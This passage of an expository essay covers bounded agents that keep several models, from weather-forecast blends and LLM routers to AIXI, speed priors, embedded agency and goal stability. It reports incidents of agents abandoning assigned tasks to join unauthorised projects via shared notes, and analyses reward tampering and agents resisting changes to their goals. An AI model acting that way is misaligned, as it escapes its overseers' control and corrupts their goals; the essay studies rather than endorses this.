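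National weather services can also average finished forecasts. Sop Nkuiate, Evans and colleagues (2026, *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend*) combined AIFS with MOGREPS-UK, the Met Office's own high-resolution ensemble for Britain. They gave 80% of the weight to whichever forecast was more accurate at each lead time. AIFS alone was less accurate than MOGREPS-UK for the first four days, but the blend beat both on all five days studied.

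A blend of AIFS and IFS did worse than a blend of either one with MOGREPS-UK because the two ECMWF systems' errors are too similar, the same problem as with correlated forecasts of the bus. This similarity is expected, since AIFS was trained on ECMWF's analyses and starts its forecasts from them. The researchers chose the weights using the same months on which they scored the blend, so its score may be slightly too favorable.

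### Caution, habit and backup

An institution can keep a model for reasons largely unrelated to the quality of its predictions, such as caution. A network trained on past weather might fail on weather without precedent. *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026) describes a study by Zhang and colleagues that supports this worry. Across thousands of record-breaking events, a high-resolution IFS forecast predicted record heat, cold and wind better than three learned models. Erich Fischer, one of the researchers, called the result a "warning shot" against replacing traditional models too quickly.

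Six months later, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found the opposite for heat. They argue that the earlier comparison was unfair because the older networks learned to minimise squared error, which rewards forecasting the average of all possible outcomes, and that average is milder than the extremes. They compared ensembles instead. In 2022, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the IFS ensemble, but only 9–17% were hotter than every forecast from WeatherNext 2, a learned model from Google DeepMind. A simple statistical correction brought IFS down to 9–16%, although the corrected forecasts still scored worse overall. The study covers only heat in a single year and did not test AIFS, so the risk of unprecedented wind or rain may still be a good reason for caution.

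IFS is also a backup. Polichtchouk and colleagues say one advantage of their hybrid is that forecasters could switch off the pull and return to the ordinary system. After 50 years of building physics-based models, ECMWF also has staff and customers who depend on them.

Habit can't be the whole explanation, because ECMWF does drop models. It used to run several outside AI systems daily for comparison, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. In May 2026, it stopped running them in real time and removed a single IFS forecast that duplicated an ensemble member. A stronger test will come if AIFS matches IFS in resolution and range of predicted variables. ECMWF would still need physics for data assimilation, but it could stop making 15-day forecasts with IFS. If it kept making them without any gain in accuracy, caution or habit would be the more likely reason.

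### Cascades

Companies that sell access to language models face a similar choice for every question a customer sends. A large model usually answers better than a small one but takes more computation. In a *cascade*, the system sends the question to the small model first. A checker examines the answer, for example by measuring how confident the small model was. If the answer passes, the customer receives it. Otherwise, the system sends the question to the large model.

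*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) gives the expected cost per question as

$$E[C]=c_A+(1-a)\,c_B,$$

where $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the costs of the small and large models and $a$ is the share of answers that pass the check. The cascade costs less than always using the large model if $a$ is greater than $c_A/c_B$. If the small model costs 1p per question and the large one 10p, the cascade saves money as long as more than 10% of the small model's answers pass. At 70%, the average cost is 4p.

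The formula leaves out the checker's mistakes, which determine whether a cascade beats the large model or only costs less. Suppose that out of 100 questions the small model answers 70 correctly and the large model 85, and that both are right on 65. A perfect checker accepts the small model's 70 correct answers and sends the other 30 questions to the large model, which gets 20 right. The cascade scores 90, more than either model alone. Now suppose the checker accepts 60 correct answers and 10 wrong ones. It still sends on 30 questions, so the cost is still 4p. The large model gets about 22 of them right, and the cascade scores about 82, less than the large model alone.

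### Routers and reasoning effort

A *router* chooses a model before any of them has answered. One common method is to estimate each model's chance of answering correctly, subtract a penalty for its cost, and pick the model with the highest score. Suppose the small model costs one penny per question, the large one costs ten, and each penny subtracts one percentage point. On an easy question, where the small model has a 95% chance of being right and the large one 97%, the scores are 94 and 87, so the router picks the small model. On a harder question, with chances of 60% and 85%, the scores are 59 and 75, so it picks the large one. Routing avoids paying for answers that will be thrown away, but a router has less information than a checker that can read the answer. *Cluster, Route, Escalate* (2026) describes a system that first routes the question, with the cost penalty set to meet a limit on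 response time, then checks the answer and moves to another model if necessary.

Providers can also vary how much computation a single model uses. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a *reasoning-effort* setting controls roughly how many. OpenAI's *A model guide for the GPT-6 family* (2026) advises companies on which model to choose and how to tune this setting. Choosing the effort is closer to deciding when to stop computing than to picking a different model.

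*RLCascadeRouter* (2026) measures how much a learned cascade can save. It uses reinforcement learning to train 21 versions, each with a different balance between score and cost. The table compares some of the best versions with GPT-5 alone and with Avengers-Pro, a leading rival router.

| System | Score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| RLCascadeRouter, low-cost version | 59.11% | 10.64 |
| Avengers-Pro, similar score | 59.10% | 16.12 |
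| GPT-5 alone | 65.12% | about 125 |
| RLCascadeRouter, middle version | 67.29% | 85.41 |
| Avengers-Pro, similar score | 67.22% | 107.88 |
| RLCascadeRouter, highest-scoring version | 68.08% | 108.07 |

The middle version scored 2.17 points more than GPT-5 and cost 31.6% less. A customer willing to give up another 8 points could save seven eighths of the remaining cost. A company that had to choose a version before seeing these scores might do slightly worse. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so the savings compared with current models may differ.

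More elaborate routers don't reliably do better. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) cites a large benchmark in which several sophisticated routers did not consistently beat simple baselines. In one comparison in *The Routing Plateau* (2026), six methods scored between 0.664 and 0.675 when cost carried no weight. One of them, which relies on the most similar past questions, scored 0.672.

Most routers also don't account for how serious a mistake would be. According to *How Often Should a Recommender Call an LLM?* (2026), earlier research on routing concentrates on how hard a question is. Questions about a film and a drug dose may be equally hard, but the one about the drug dose warrants the better model, as the shipping company's most valuable cargo did.

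### ChatGPT's router

OpenAI released GPT-5 to a very large number of users in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needs, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI continuously trains the router on measured correctness, which responses users prefer, and when users switch models themselves.

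A manual switch is a useful sign of a routing error, but it reveals only the errors users notice. Someone who gets a confident wrong answer from the fast model may never switch, and someone who waits for the reasoning model to answer an easy question may not realise that the fast model would have been enough. Fortune (2025) reports that many early users disliked the router for a different reason, which was that they resented losing control over which model they got.

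In December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching to the reasoning model for free users and subscribers to its low-cost Go plan (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*). *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) reports that the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7%, but had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users because people preferred speed to better answers. If so, the router gave too little weight to waiting time, a mistake that no measure of correctness would detect. The change also saved OpenAI money, which may have been reason enough to make it. Subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans kept the router.

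OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5 system card that it planned to merge the fast and reasoning models "in the near future". Yet in November 2026, it was still adding models for a selector to choose from. Sood (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter* that Dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, would pick between models such as GPT-6 Astra and the faster GPT-6.1 Terra for each task, and could use more than one. OpenAI's continued use of several models despite its plan suggests that differences in cost and speed still matter. But a company also has commercial reasons to sell several products, such as charging different customers different prices.

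### Whole predictors and an agent's own models

A router is only partly like a bounded agent's selector. The driver's map and her feel for the wheel cover different aspects of one journey, and she keeps the same memory and destination as she switches between them. GPT-5's fast and reasoning models each cover streets, steering and nearly everything else. The router chooses which network answers a question, but not which world-model that network uses internally. ECMWF's hybrid is closer to the driver in this respect, because IFS takes in the learned forecast while it runs.

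When the driver relies on the quicker model, she both saves time and bears the consequences if it misleads her, but when a company's router picks the smaller model, the company saves computation and the customer gets any wrong answers. A router trained to suit the company may therefore choose the smaller model more often than the customer would, even if it estimates the accuracy of both models perfectly.

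## What AIXI leaves out when computation has a cost

Unlike forecasters and AI companies, AIXI never has to choose among models, because its formula ignores how long they take to run. Hutter left running time out on purpose, and in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* he credits the theory's elegance partly to separating the amount of data an agent needs from the amount of computation.

An encrypted message can be secret from a bounded agent but hardly secret from AIXI. Anyone can look up the public key that a bank uses to scramble its messages, and a short program can unscramble them by finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give part of the key. For keys of ordinary size, the program would run for longer than any bounded agent could wait. AIXI doesn't have to wait, because it gets the output of every program at once.

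### AIXItl

Hutter's own attempt to bring computation back is AIXItl, a version of AIXI described in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). It allows programs of at most $l$ bits and gives each one at most $t$ steps per decision. These programs are complete policies, unlike the environment programs in AIXI's formula. Each one reads the history so far, proposes an action and claims a figure for the reward it will earn. AIXItl works as follows:

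1. Before its first decision, it goes through every possible proof of a fixed length and keeps the programs that it can prove never claim too much. The standard is the average reward a program would earn over AIXI's own mixture of environments.
2. It discards any program longer than $l$ bits.
3. At each decision, it runs all the remaining programs. If one has not answered after $t$ steps, AIXItl stops it and treats its claim as zero.
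4. It takes the action proposed by the program with the highest claim.

There can be about $2^l$ programs, so a decision takes on the order of $t\times 2^l$ steps. If $l$ is 100 bits, about the length of a dozen typed letters, and AIXItl runs the programs one after another for one second each, a single decision takes about $4\times10^{22}$ years. AIXItl must also search for proofs, which typically takes far longer because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

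AIXItl does give a limited reason to use a low-fidelity model. Suppose one policy calculates the load on a bridge with general relativity and can't finish in $t$ steps, while another uses Newton's mechanics and can. AIXItl counts the relativistic policy's estimate of its own expected reward as zero, so it follows the Newtonian policy, provided it has proved that this policy never overestimates its expected reward. But using the Newtonian policy saves no computation, because AIXItl runs all the other programs as well. A policy that answers in one step also has no advantage over one that needs all $t$.

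The need for proof rules out many useful models. Hutter concedes that some programs may choose good actions quickly but take far too long to justify them. The driver's feel for the wheel is a model of this kind. Hutter also points out that one policy may steer towards a situation that only it can handle, then lose control to a policy with a higher claim. The new policy is then like someone taking over another player's chess game halfway through.

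Hutter also considers a time-limited version of AIXI, which averages only over world-models that run within $t$ steps. If the true law is too slow to qualify, most of the weight will usually go to the fast law that has predicted best, as it did to the better of the two false models of the late bus. This agent could keep Newton's mechanics with an allowance for error. It would do so because the true theory is too slow to include, whereas an engineer who knows both theories uses Newton's to save time.

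### Speed priors

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002 that an ideal predictor should give less weight to slow programs. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study Schmidhuber's *speed prior* and a variant that is easier to read:

$$S(x)=\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}.$$

The sum runs over the programs $p$ that print the observed string $x$. As in the Solomonoff prior, $\ell(p)$ is a program's length in bits. The new term, $t(p,x)$, is the number of steps $p$ takes to print $x$. Doubling a program's running time halves its weight, as does adding one bit to its length. For example, a 10-bit program that runs for $2^{20}$ (about a million) steps has a weight of $2^{-30}$, while a 15-bit program that runs for 64 steps has a weight of $2^{-21}$, which is 512 times as much. The Solomonoff prior would give the shorter program 32 times the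 weight of the longer one.

A speed prior can therefore favour a fast program over a slow one that makes the same predictions, but it gives no weight to a program that the data have refuted. A Newtonian program would again need a table of corrections to stay in the sum. If it ran 1,000 times faster than a relativistic program, its speed would offset only about 10 bits of corrections, and the table would keep growing as astronomers made more observations. In the long run, the Newtonian program's weight would become negligible under the speed prior almost as surely as it does under AIXI.

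A speed prior also penalizes the wrong computation. It assigns low probability to worlds that take a long time to compute, but it doesn't penalize the agent's own computation, which is enormous. Filan and colleagues show that the time needed to compute Schmidhuber's prior grows at most exponentially with the length of the observations, while their bound for the variant is doubly exponential.

They also prove that no method can approximate either prior closely in polynomial time, the usual standard for a practical algorithm. Suppose a fast method existed. A program could run it and always print the symbol to which the method gives the lower probability, and that program would also be fast. Predictors based on these priors make very few mistakes on any fixed sequence that a fast program can print, but the method would be wrong about every symbol in this one, so it can't exist.

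Shane Legg used a similar argument in 2006 to show that powerful predictors must be complex. A program that generates a sequence contradicting a predictor needs only a copy of the predictor and a short instruction to output the opposite of each prediction, so it is barely longer than the predictor. A computable predictor that can learn every sequence generated by a program of up to a million bits must therefore be at least about a million bits long. This means a bounded agent can't learn to predict a very wide range of sequences with one short, general method. The complexity it needs could be in one large network just as well as in many specialised models.

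### Counting the agent's own work

Sunehag counts the work that the agent itself does. In this framework, an agent starts in some state, which includes everything it has stored, and tries to reach a required level of performance on a task. It may also receive a hint of up to $\lambda$ bits. The *least work* $w(\lambda)$ is the smallest amount of computation with which it can succeed. The *work-bounded complexity* is the length of the shortest hint that lets it succeed with a work budget of $b$:

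$$K(b)=\min\{\lambda : w(\lambda)\le b\}.$$

Suppose an agent has to find a 20-bit password by testing candidates in numerical order, and the password is the last one, twenty 1s. Without a hint, the agent needs 1,048,576 tests. Each correct bit at the start of the password halves that number, so an agent that can run only 1,000 tests needs an 11-bit hint. The task has a short description, "find the string that the lock accepts", and an agent with unlimited computation would need no hint. The complexity of a thing for a bounded agent therefore depends on how much work the agent can do.

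### A shortcut along a row of cells

One of Sunehag's examples is a *cellular automaton*, a row of cells that each contain 0 or 1 and all change at once by a fixed rule. At each step, a cell becomes 0 if it matches its right-hand neighbour and 1 if it differs. The task is to find the value of the first cell after $T$ steps.

For four steps, the agent needs the first five cells. If they are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, the first step gives 1, 1, 0, 1. The next three steps give 0, 1, 1; then 1, 0; and finally 1. This takes $4+3+2+1=10$ cell updates. In general, $T$ steps take $T(T+1)/2$ updates, so the work grows in proportion to $T^2$.

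When $T$ is a power of two, there is a shortcut. After two steps, the middle one of three cells has affected the result twice, and the two effects cancel. The first cell therefore depends only on its own starting value and the starting value of the cell two places along. Repeated doubling gives the general rule

$$a_i(2^n)=a_i(0)\oplus a_{i+2^n}(0),$$

where $a_i(t)$ is the value of cell $i$ after $t$ steps and $\oplus$ gives 0 for two equal values and 1 for two different ones. In the example, the end cells are 1 and 0, so the answer is 1, as before. For 1,024 steps, the agent compares two cells instead of making 524,800 updates. The work still grows in proportion to $T$, because the machine in this example has to move along the row one cell at a time.

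AIXI gains nothing from the shortcut. If a program that simulates every step and a program that uses the shortcut print the same observations, AIXI keeps both in its sum and distinguishes them only by length. But a bounded agent may need the shortcut to get an answer at all.

The shortcut gives exactly the right answer when $T$ is a power of two, but it can fail otherwise. With the same cells and only three steps, comparing the first and fourth cells gives 0, while the correct answer is 1. An agent that stores the shortcut therefore has to store this condition too. It also needs a reason to trust the rule, such as a proof, because checking each answer by simulation would take as much work as before.

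### Stored results and when they pay

The rules of chess determine whether any position with only a few pieces left is a win, a draw or a loss, but working out the answer for every such position takes a great deal of computation. A chess program can do this once, store the results in an *endgame table*, and look them up from then on. Sunehag calls anything an agent retains that reduces the minimum work it needs to do a task *work-reducing information*.

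A table is worth building if it saves more work than it takes to build and maintain. Suppose it takes a million units of work to build, saves 50 units per game and takes 10 units per game to maintain. After 25,000 games, it has saved as much work as it has taken. If the positions it covers come up less and less often, maintaining it can eventually take more work than it has ever saved. Sunehag's comparison of long-term plans also includes the work of deciding what to build and keep.

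The endgame table and the cellular-automaton shortcut are both exact, but the framework also gives agents a reason to keep false models, because an approximation may be good enough for the level of performance a task requires. A chess program that judges positions by rough rules may need very little computation to reach a modest standard, but it may never reach the higher standard of a program that searches deeply, however much computation it uses. In Sunehag's terms, neither dominates the other. An agent whose tasks require different standards therefore has a reason to keep both methods, as the shipping company did with its two models.

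An agent can even use a routine that is often wrong, if it can test the answers. In one of Sunehag's constructions, the agent alternates steps of a candidate routine with steps of a slow, exhaustive search. It returns the routine's answer only if the answer passes a test, so a wrong answer only wastes some work. The agent then keeps whichever routine needed the least total work on a set of training tasks, though that routine isn't guaranteed to save work on later tasks.

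Sunehag thus accounts for the computation that AIXI's formula leaves out, but the results don't show whether an agent keeps its goal, because they only compare how much work it takes to pursue a goal fixed in advance. Sunehag also describes incidents in 2026 in which OpenAI agents left findings and tasks for each other in shared files, and some agents that read these notes abandoned their own tasks to join unauthorised projects. The evidence for this comes from incident reports, and the theorems neither predict this behaviour nor rule it out.

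### An agent smaller than its world

In *Embedded Agency*, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant describe a limit that faster computers would not remove. They compare AIXI to a man playing a video game who can hold every possible version of the game in his head. He is outside the game and, in effect, larger than it. A robot in a factory, by contrast, is part of the factory. An exact model of the factory would have to include every detail of the robot, including the model itself. Because the robot is smaller than the factory, its model has to leave things out, and the truth may not be among its hypotheses.

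AIXI is still guaranteed to predict almost as well as any hypothesis in its mixture, even if all of them are false. If a hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/1,024, the mixture always gives the whole course of events at least 1/1,024 of the probability that the hypothesis gives it. But Demski and Garrabrant note that the existing proofs that AIXI *acts* well all assume that one of its hypotheses is true.

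Without that assumption, an agent's beliefs may never settle. Suppose the passenger whose bus is late on half of all mornings has two models, one that gives a 60% chance of lateness and one that gives 40%. Each late morning multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% model by 1.5, and each punctual one divides them by 1.5. If she starts with equal confidence in both, she will be about 98% sure of the 60% model whenever late mornings outnumber punctual ones by ten. Eventually she will be just as sure of the 40% model, and she will keep switching between them for as long as she takes the bus.

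An agent can have the true theory and be unable to work out what follows from it. Demski and Garrabrant call this *logical uncertainty*. A chess player who knows the rules perfectly can still be unsure whether a position is winning. Standard probability theory can't represent this uncertainty, because it assumes that anyone who believes a theory knows all its consequences. AIXI meets that assumption, but a bounded agent doesn't, so it may use a false model to estimate the consequences of a theory it accepts. Engineers do this when they accept general relativity but calculate with Newtonian mechanics.

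Demski and Garrabrant also discuss agents with models at several levels, such as one of atoms and another of tables and chairs. These models may contradict each other. A contradiction can be harmless, since the agent knows that some of the models are approximations, but it can also be a sign that one of them needs correcting. Standard probability theory gives little help in telling these cases apart, because it treats contradictory models as competing hypotheses. An agent can use the theory of metareasoning to decide when a more accurate model is worth running, but the theory doesn't explain how to translate between a model of atoms and a model of chairs.

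### Putting AIXI inside its world

AIXI can't be one of its own hypotheses, because they are all computable and AIXI isn't. Two AIXI agents in the same world therefore can't model each other correctly. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) reviews several attempts to solve this.

The most direct approach is to let AIXI predict its own actions the same way it predicts its observations. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, for some sequences of actions, this version never learns a very simple environment that only repeats the agent's last action back to it. Nobody knows whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence. A small change to the way it calculates probabilities lets it learn any environment that involves no chance.

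Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed in 2023, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It predicts its own later actions and plans only one step ahead. Reflective AIXI can include agents like itself among its hypotheses because it uses an imaginary device called a reflective oracle, which answers questions about machines that can themselves consult the oracle. The oracle answers at random when a definite answer would cause a paradox. A procedure can get ever closer to such an oracle's answers, which Wyeth and Hutter consider a promising route to approximating AIXI. However, they call reflective AIXI's unlimited computation a serious limitation.

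*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* builds on these ideas and shows that an agent can change its behaviour when it counts itself as part of the world. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In classical game theory, betrayal is the rational choice even against an exact copy of oneself. An agent that predicts its own actions can recognise that its copy will make the same choice, so it can cooperate. Some conclusions about AIXI therefore depend on the assumption that it is separate from its world, and they might change without that assumption even if computation were unlimited.

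But the new ideal agent still gains nothing from explicit reasoning, because its predictions already take full account of everything it has observed. The paper notes that a real predictor, such as a language model, can benefit from reasoning step by step, which adds computation but no new information. These extensions therefore model the agent as part of its world but leave out how much computation it needs. AIXItl and speed priors account for running time but still place the agent outside its world.

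Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian approach, which Wyeth and Hutter count as a more extreme departure from AIXI, deals with missing hypotheses differently, by allowing a hypothesis to describe only part of the environment. The agent then chooses the policy with the best worst case over everything left open. This is closer to a bounded agent's situation. The driver's feel for the wheel, for example, describes only part of her journey.

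### The dispute over ideal agents

Richard Ngo doubts that any of this theory helps us understand real thinking. In *Against strong bayesianism*, he imagines a machine with a table that lists the best action for every possible sequence of inputs over the next million years. It would behave like a superintelligence for all that time while only looking up answers, and nobody would study it to learn how an intelligent machine reasons. Ngo uses the example to criticize the ideal predictor based on Solomonoff's prior, which is also the predictive half of AIXI.

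Ngo adds that the ideal is a bad guide for people who try to imitate it. An ideal reasoner never reconsiders old evidence, because it understood all the implications at the time. It considers every far-fetched hypothesis, and it gains nothing from making a prediction before it sees the result. Bounded reasoners should usually look for new implications in old evidence, ignore most far-fetched hypotheses, and make predictions in advance to stop themselves from explaining away the results.

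Readers of the essay replied that science is full of useful ideals. One compared the ideal predictor to the Carnot engine, an imaginary heat engine that wastes as little energy as the laws of physics allow. Another noted that computer scientists judge algorithms by how they behave on infinitely large inputs, and usually learn something about how they behave on real ones. But the theoretically fastest methods for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) are useless in practice, because they are faster only for impossibly large matrices. One commenter concluded that researchers should show that an idealisation works in each new field before relying on it there.

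AIXI is comparable to a Carnot engine, which sets a limit on efficiency that no real engine can beat. A Carnot engine would have to run infinitely slowly, so an engineer who copied it would get no power. AIXI likewise sets a limit on the average reward any agent can earn, but it is a poor design for an agent with a deadline.

Hutter makes a similar concession in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. AIXI needs no special methods in theory, but Hutter says that in practice designers should supply special-purpose algorithms from the start, probably many of them, to reduce computation. He still defends AIXI as a definition of intelligence from which researchers can derive more practical systems. Researchers did this with Solomonoff's theory of prediction, scaling it down into a usable statistical method that prefers whichever model gives the shortest description of the data.

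Researchers can treat AIXI itself as a low-fidelity model of an agent, valid only under certain conditions. To tell whether a claim about AIXI also applies to a bounded agent, they need to check whether the argument for it assumes unlimited computation. The table sorts the main claims by whether their arguments make this assumption.

| Claim about AIXI | For a bounded agent |
|---|---|
| No agent earns more on average over all computable environments, weighted by simplicity | Holds, as a limit on what the agent can earn |
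| A mixture predicts nearly as well as the best hypothesis in it | Holds for any set of hypotheses the agent can afford to run |
| Every hypothesis that fits the evidence should affect the decision | Holds only where consulting the hypothesis is worth the computation |
| A model that the data have refuted is useless | Fails, because the model may give good enough answers with less work |
| Two programs with the same predictions differ only in length | Fails, because one may need far less work |
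| Further thought about the same evidence has no value | Fails |
| If the environment is computable, the true hypothesis is in the mixture | Fails if the agent is too small to hold it |

Some claims about AIXI fail even when computation is free. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a badly chosen reference machine can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy that earns a reasonable reward. The prior then gives most of its weight to an environment in which all reward stops forever as soon as AIXI departs from that policy. AIXI therefore never departs from it and never discovers that the prediction is false. A bounded agent can get stuck in the same way if one of its first models predicts disaster from the experiment that would refute it, and no amount of extra computation would help.

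## Theoretical arguments about stable goals in agents with many models

AIXI can't change its goal, because the goal is part of the fixed formula that defines AIXI. That tells us little about a robot whose goal is stored in memory that the robot might learn to edit. The usual argument that such an agent would leave its goal alone doesn't depend on AIXI. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, concluded that almost all advanced AI systems will protect their goals from modification, and Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated the argument more carefully.

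### Why a capable agent would protect its goal

The argument has four premises:

1. The agent has a final goal, something it pursues for its own sake, and it chooses the actions that it expects to achieve most of that goal.
2. Its future actions will affect how much of the goal it achieves.
3. It will achieve more of the goal if its future self still has the goal.
4. It can foresee this, and it can influence which goals its future self has.

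The agent therefore has a reason to prevent changes to its final goal. In a talk about the paper, Omohundro (2009, *AGI-08 Talk*) gives the example of an agent that loves books, to which an arsonist suggests burning them instead. Suppose the agent expects to save 1,000 books if it keeps its goal and to burn 1,000 if it accepts the new one. It judges both futures by its current goal, so it refuses. The argument covers only final goals, so the agent may well switch from rescuing atlases to rescuing novels when it learns that novels are in more danger.

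Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized the argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it requires two conditions. The agent must foresee how a modification will change its later behaviour, and it must evaluate the future with its current *utility function*, which assigns a number to how good each possible course of events is.

Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for legal moves and for wins. A bug lets it type a command that permanently sets its utility to 1. If the agent scores the future with the utility function it will have by then, it will type the command and have no more reason to play well. If it uses its present function, it will give the command a low score, because typing it would lead to fewer wins. Everitt and colleagues prove that when an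 ideal agent predicts the effects of changing itself and judges them by its present utility function, its changes never make its later behaviour worse by that original standard. It can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

Premise 3 introduces the assumption of a single model. To compare two futures, the agent has to predict them and score them in the same terms. In the mathematical version, the agent makes every prediction from one set of beliefs, and its utility function applies directly to the predicted sequences of actions and observations. If the book-loving agent plans with one model of paper fibres and another of library budgets, and neither represents books, the argument doesn't determine how its goal applies to either model's predictions.

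Bostrom lists several exceptions, including one that matters for agents with limited memory. Suppose part of an agent's goal concerns meteor strikes, and storing that part lowers the agent's expected utility by 2. If it would improve the agent's decisions by 100 in a situation that has a 1% chance of arising, it adds only 1 on average, so the agent does better by its own standard if it deletes that part. An agent may also change its goal so that others can trust its promises. Under this argument, then, agents have a reason to preserve their goals, but other reasons can outweigh it.

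### What AIXI wants

The reward is the only measure of what is good in AIXI's formula, and *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) treats it as the utility of AIXI's history at each step. An operator could send a reward for every diamond AIXI makes, but AIXI would be maximising the reward. If it could get the same rewards by seizing control of the signal, that would be equally good under the formula. Omohundro describes the same weakness in a chess robot whose goal is to increase the win count in its memory, which it can do without playing.

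Giving AIXI a goal about diamonds is hard because its models are arbitrary programs. We know what a program's outputs mean, since they are predictions of AIXI's observations and rewards. But there is no general method for finding the diamonds inside a program, even one that simulates the world atom by atom. Rewarding AIXI for pictures of diamonds doesn't help, because it could put a picture in front of its camera.

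*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces the sum of rewards with a much wider class of utility functions. Its version of AIXI can have any goal that assigns a number to each history of actions and observations, as long as the function is continuous, which means that two histories have nearly the same utility if they agree for long enough. Without this condition there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step $t$ earns $1-1/t$. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever earns nothing.

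With the wider class, researchers must also decide how to handle models that stop making predictions. Some programs in AIXI's mixture do so after a finite number of steps, and no algorithm can filter them all out. Researchers have usually interpreted this as a chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter propose treating it as ignorance about what comes next, and they study an agent that assumes the worst continuation.

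Whether the end of an interaction means death or ignorance can change what the agent does. In one of their examples, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives 2, but each time there is a 50% chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. Rewards at step $t$ have a weight of $2^{-t}$. If the end means death, always taking action 1 is worth 1 and always taking action 2 is worth 2/3. If it means ignorance, always taking action 2 is worth 4/3, because even the worst continuation gives 1 at every step, the smallest reward in this example. The agent's preference reverses although its goal and its model are the same. A bounded agent has to make a similar choice about what the end means whenever it leaves a model's region of validity.

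Wyeth and Hutter's agent still has no goal about the world. Its utility depends on what it does and observes, so it can value a history in which its instruments indicate diamonds. To make it value the diamonds themselves, someone would have to supply a rule that estimates the number of diamonds from any history, and that rule would need a model that represents diamonds.

### The diamond maximiser

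Suppose programmers build an agent to make as much diamond as possible. They know about atoms but not about atomic nuclei, so they give it a model in which each atom has a type and a list of the atoms bonded to it. Carbon is type 6, and the agent's goal is to maximise the number of type-6 atoms bonded to four other type-6 atoms.

The agent then does experiments and discovers nuclei. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons, but no type-6 atoms. If its utility function counts only type-6 atoms, every plan in the new model scores zero, so the agent will act entirely on the small probability that the old model is right. Suppose instead that its programmers have restricted it to models of worlds made of atoms. The simplest such model that fits the experiments may describe a vast computer, built of atoms, that simulates nuclear physics and sends the results to the agent's camera.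 The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the imaginary universe outside that computer.

We would want the agent to conclude that carbon atoms are nuclei with six protons, plus their electrons, and to keep making diamonds. But it would still have to decide whether a diamond made of carbon-14 should count. Most carbon nuclei have six neutrons, but carbon-14 nuclei have eight. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds, and the old model didn't distinguish it from other carbon. The agent can't settle the question using the experiments that revealed neutrons.

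De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, named this problem the *ontological crisis*. It occurs when an agent's goal is defined over the states of one model and the agent comes to believe another. The agent can't plan until it works out what the goal means in the new one. De Blanc points out that AIXI avoids the problem because its goal refers only to its inputs, which stay the same whatever it believes about their causes. But the people who build an agent usually care about its effects on the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those.

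New physics is a rare cause of such a crisis. A bounded agent is likely to face one much earlier, when it finds a more efficient way to represent something it already understands. If it starts to plan with tonnes of gemstone instead of individual atoms, it has to connect its goal to the new quantity even though its beliefs about physics haven't changed.

### Translating a utility function

De Blanc proposes a method for models with a finite number of hidden states. In each model, an action changes the state with certain probabilities, and each state produces observations with certain probabilities. The old model is $O_0$ and the new one is $O_1$. The method works as follows:

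1. Write each model as tables of probabilities. $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ give the effect of action $x$ in the two models, and $A_0$ and $A_1$ give the observations.
2. Choose a trial translation $\phi$, which assigns to each new state a probability of corresponding to each old state. Choose another, $\phi^{-1}$, for the opposite direction. Despite the notation, it need not be an exact inverse.
3. Test whether the old model can stand in for the new one. Translate a new state into old terms, apply an action in the old model, translate the result back, and compare it with the new model's own prediction. Then run the same test in the other direction, and compare the observations too.
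4. Adjust both translations to reduce the total mismatch.
5. Give each new state the average utility of the old states that it corresponds to.

The total mismatch is

$$\sum_x D\big(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi\big)+D\big(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi\big)+\sum_x D\big(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1}\big)+D\big(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1}\big),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another.

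De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand in the rightmost one. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or in between. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. A simple search, started from ten random points, found the translation below. The last column shows the same translation applied to a different goal, standing in the third cell from the left.

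| New cell | Old cell it corresponds to | Utility, goal was old cell 4 | Utility, goal was old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

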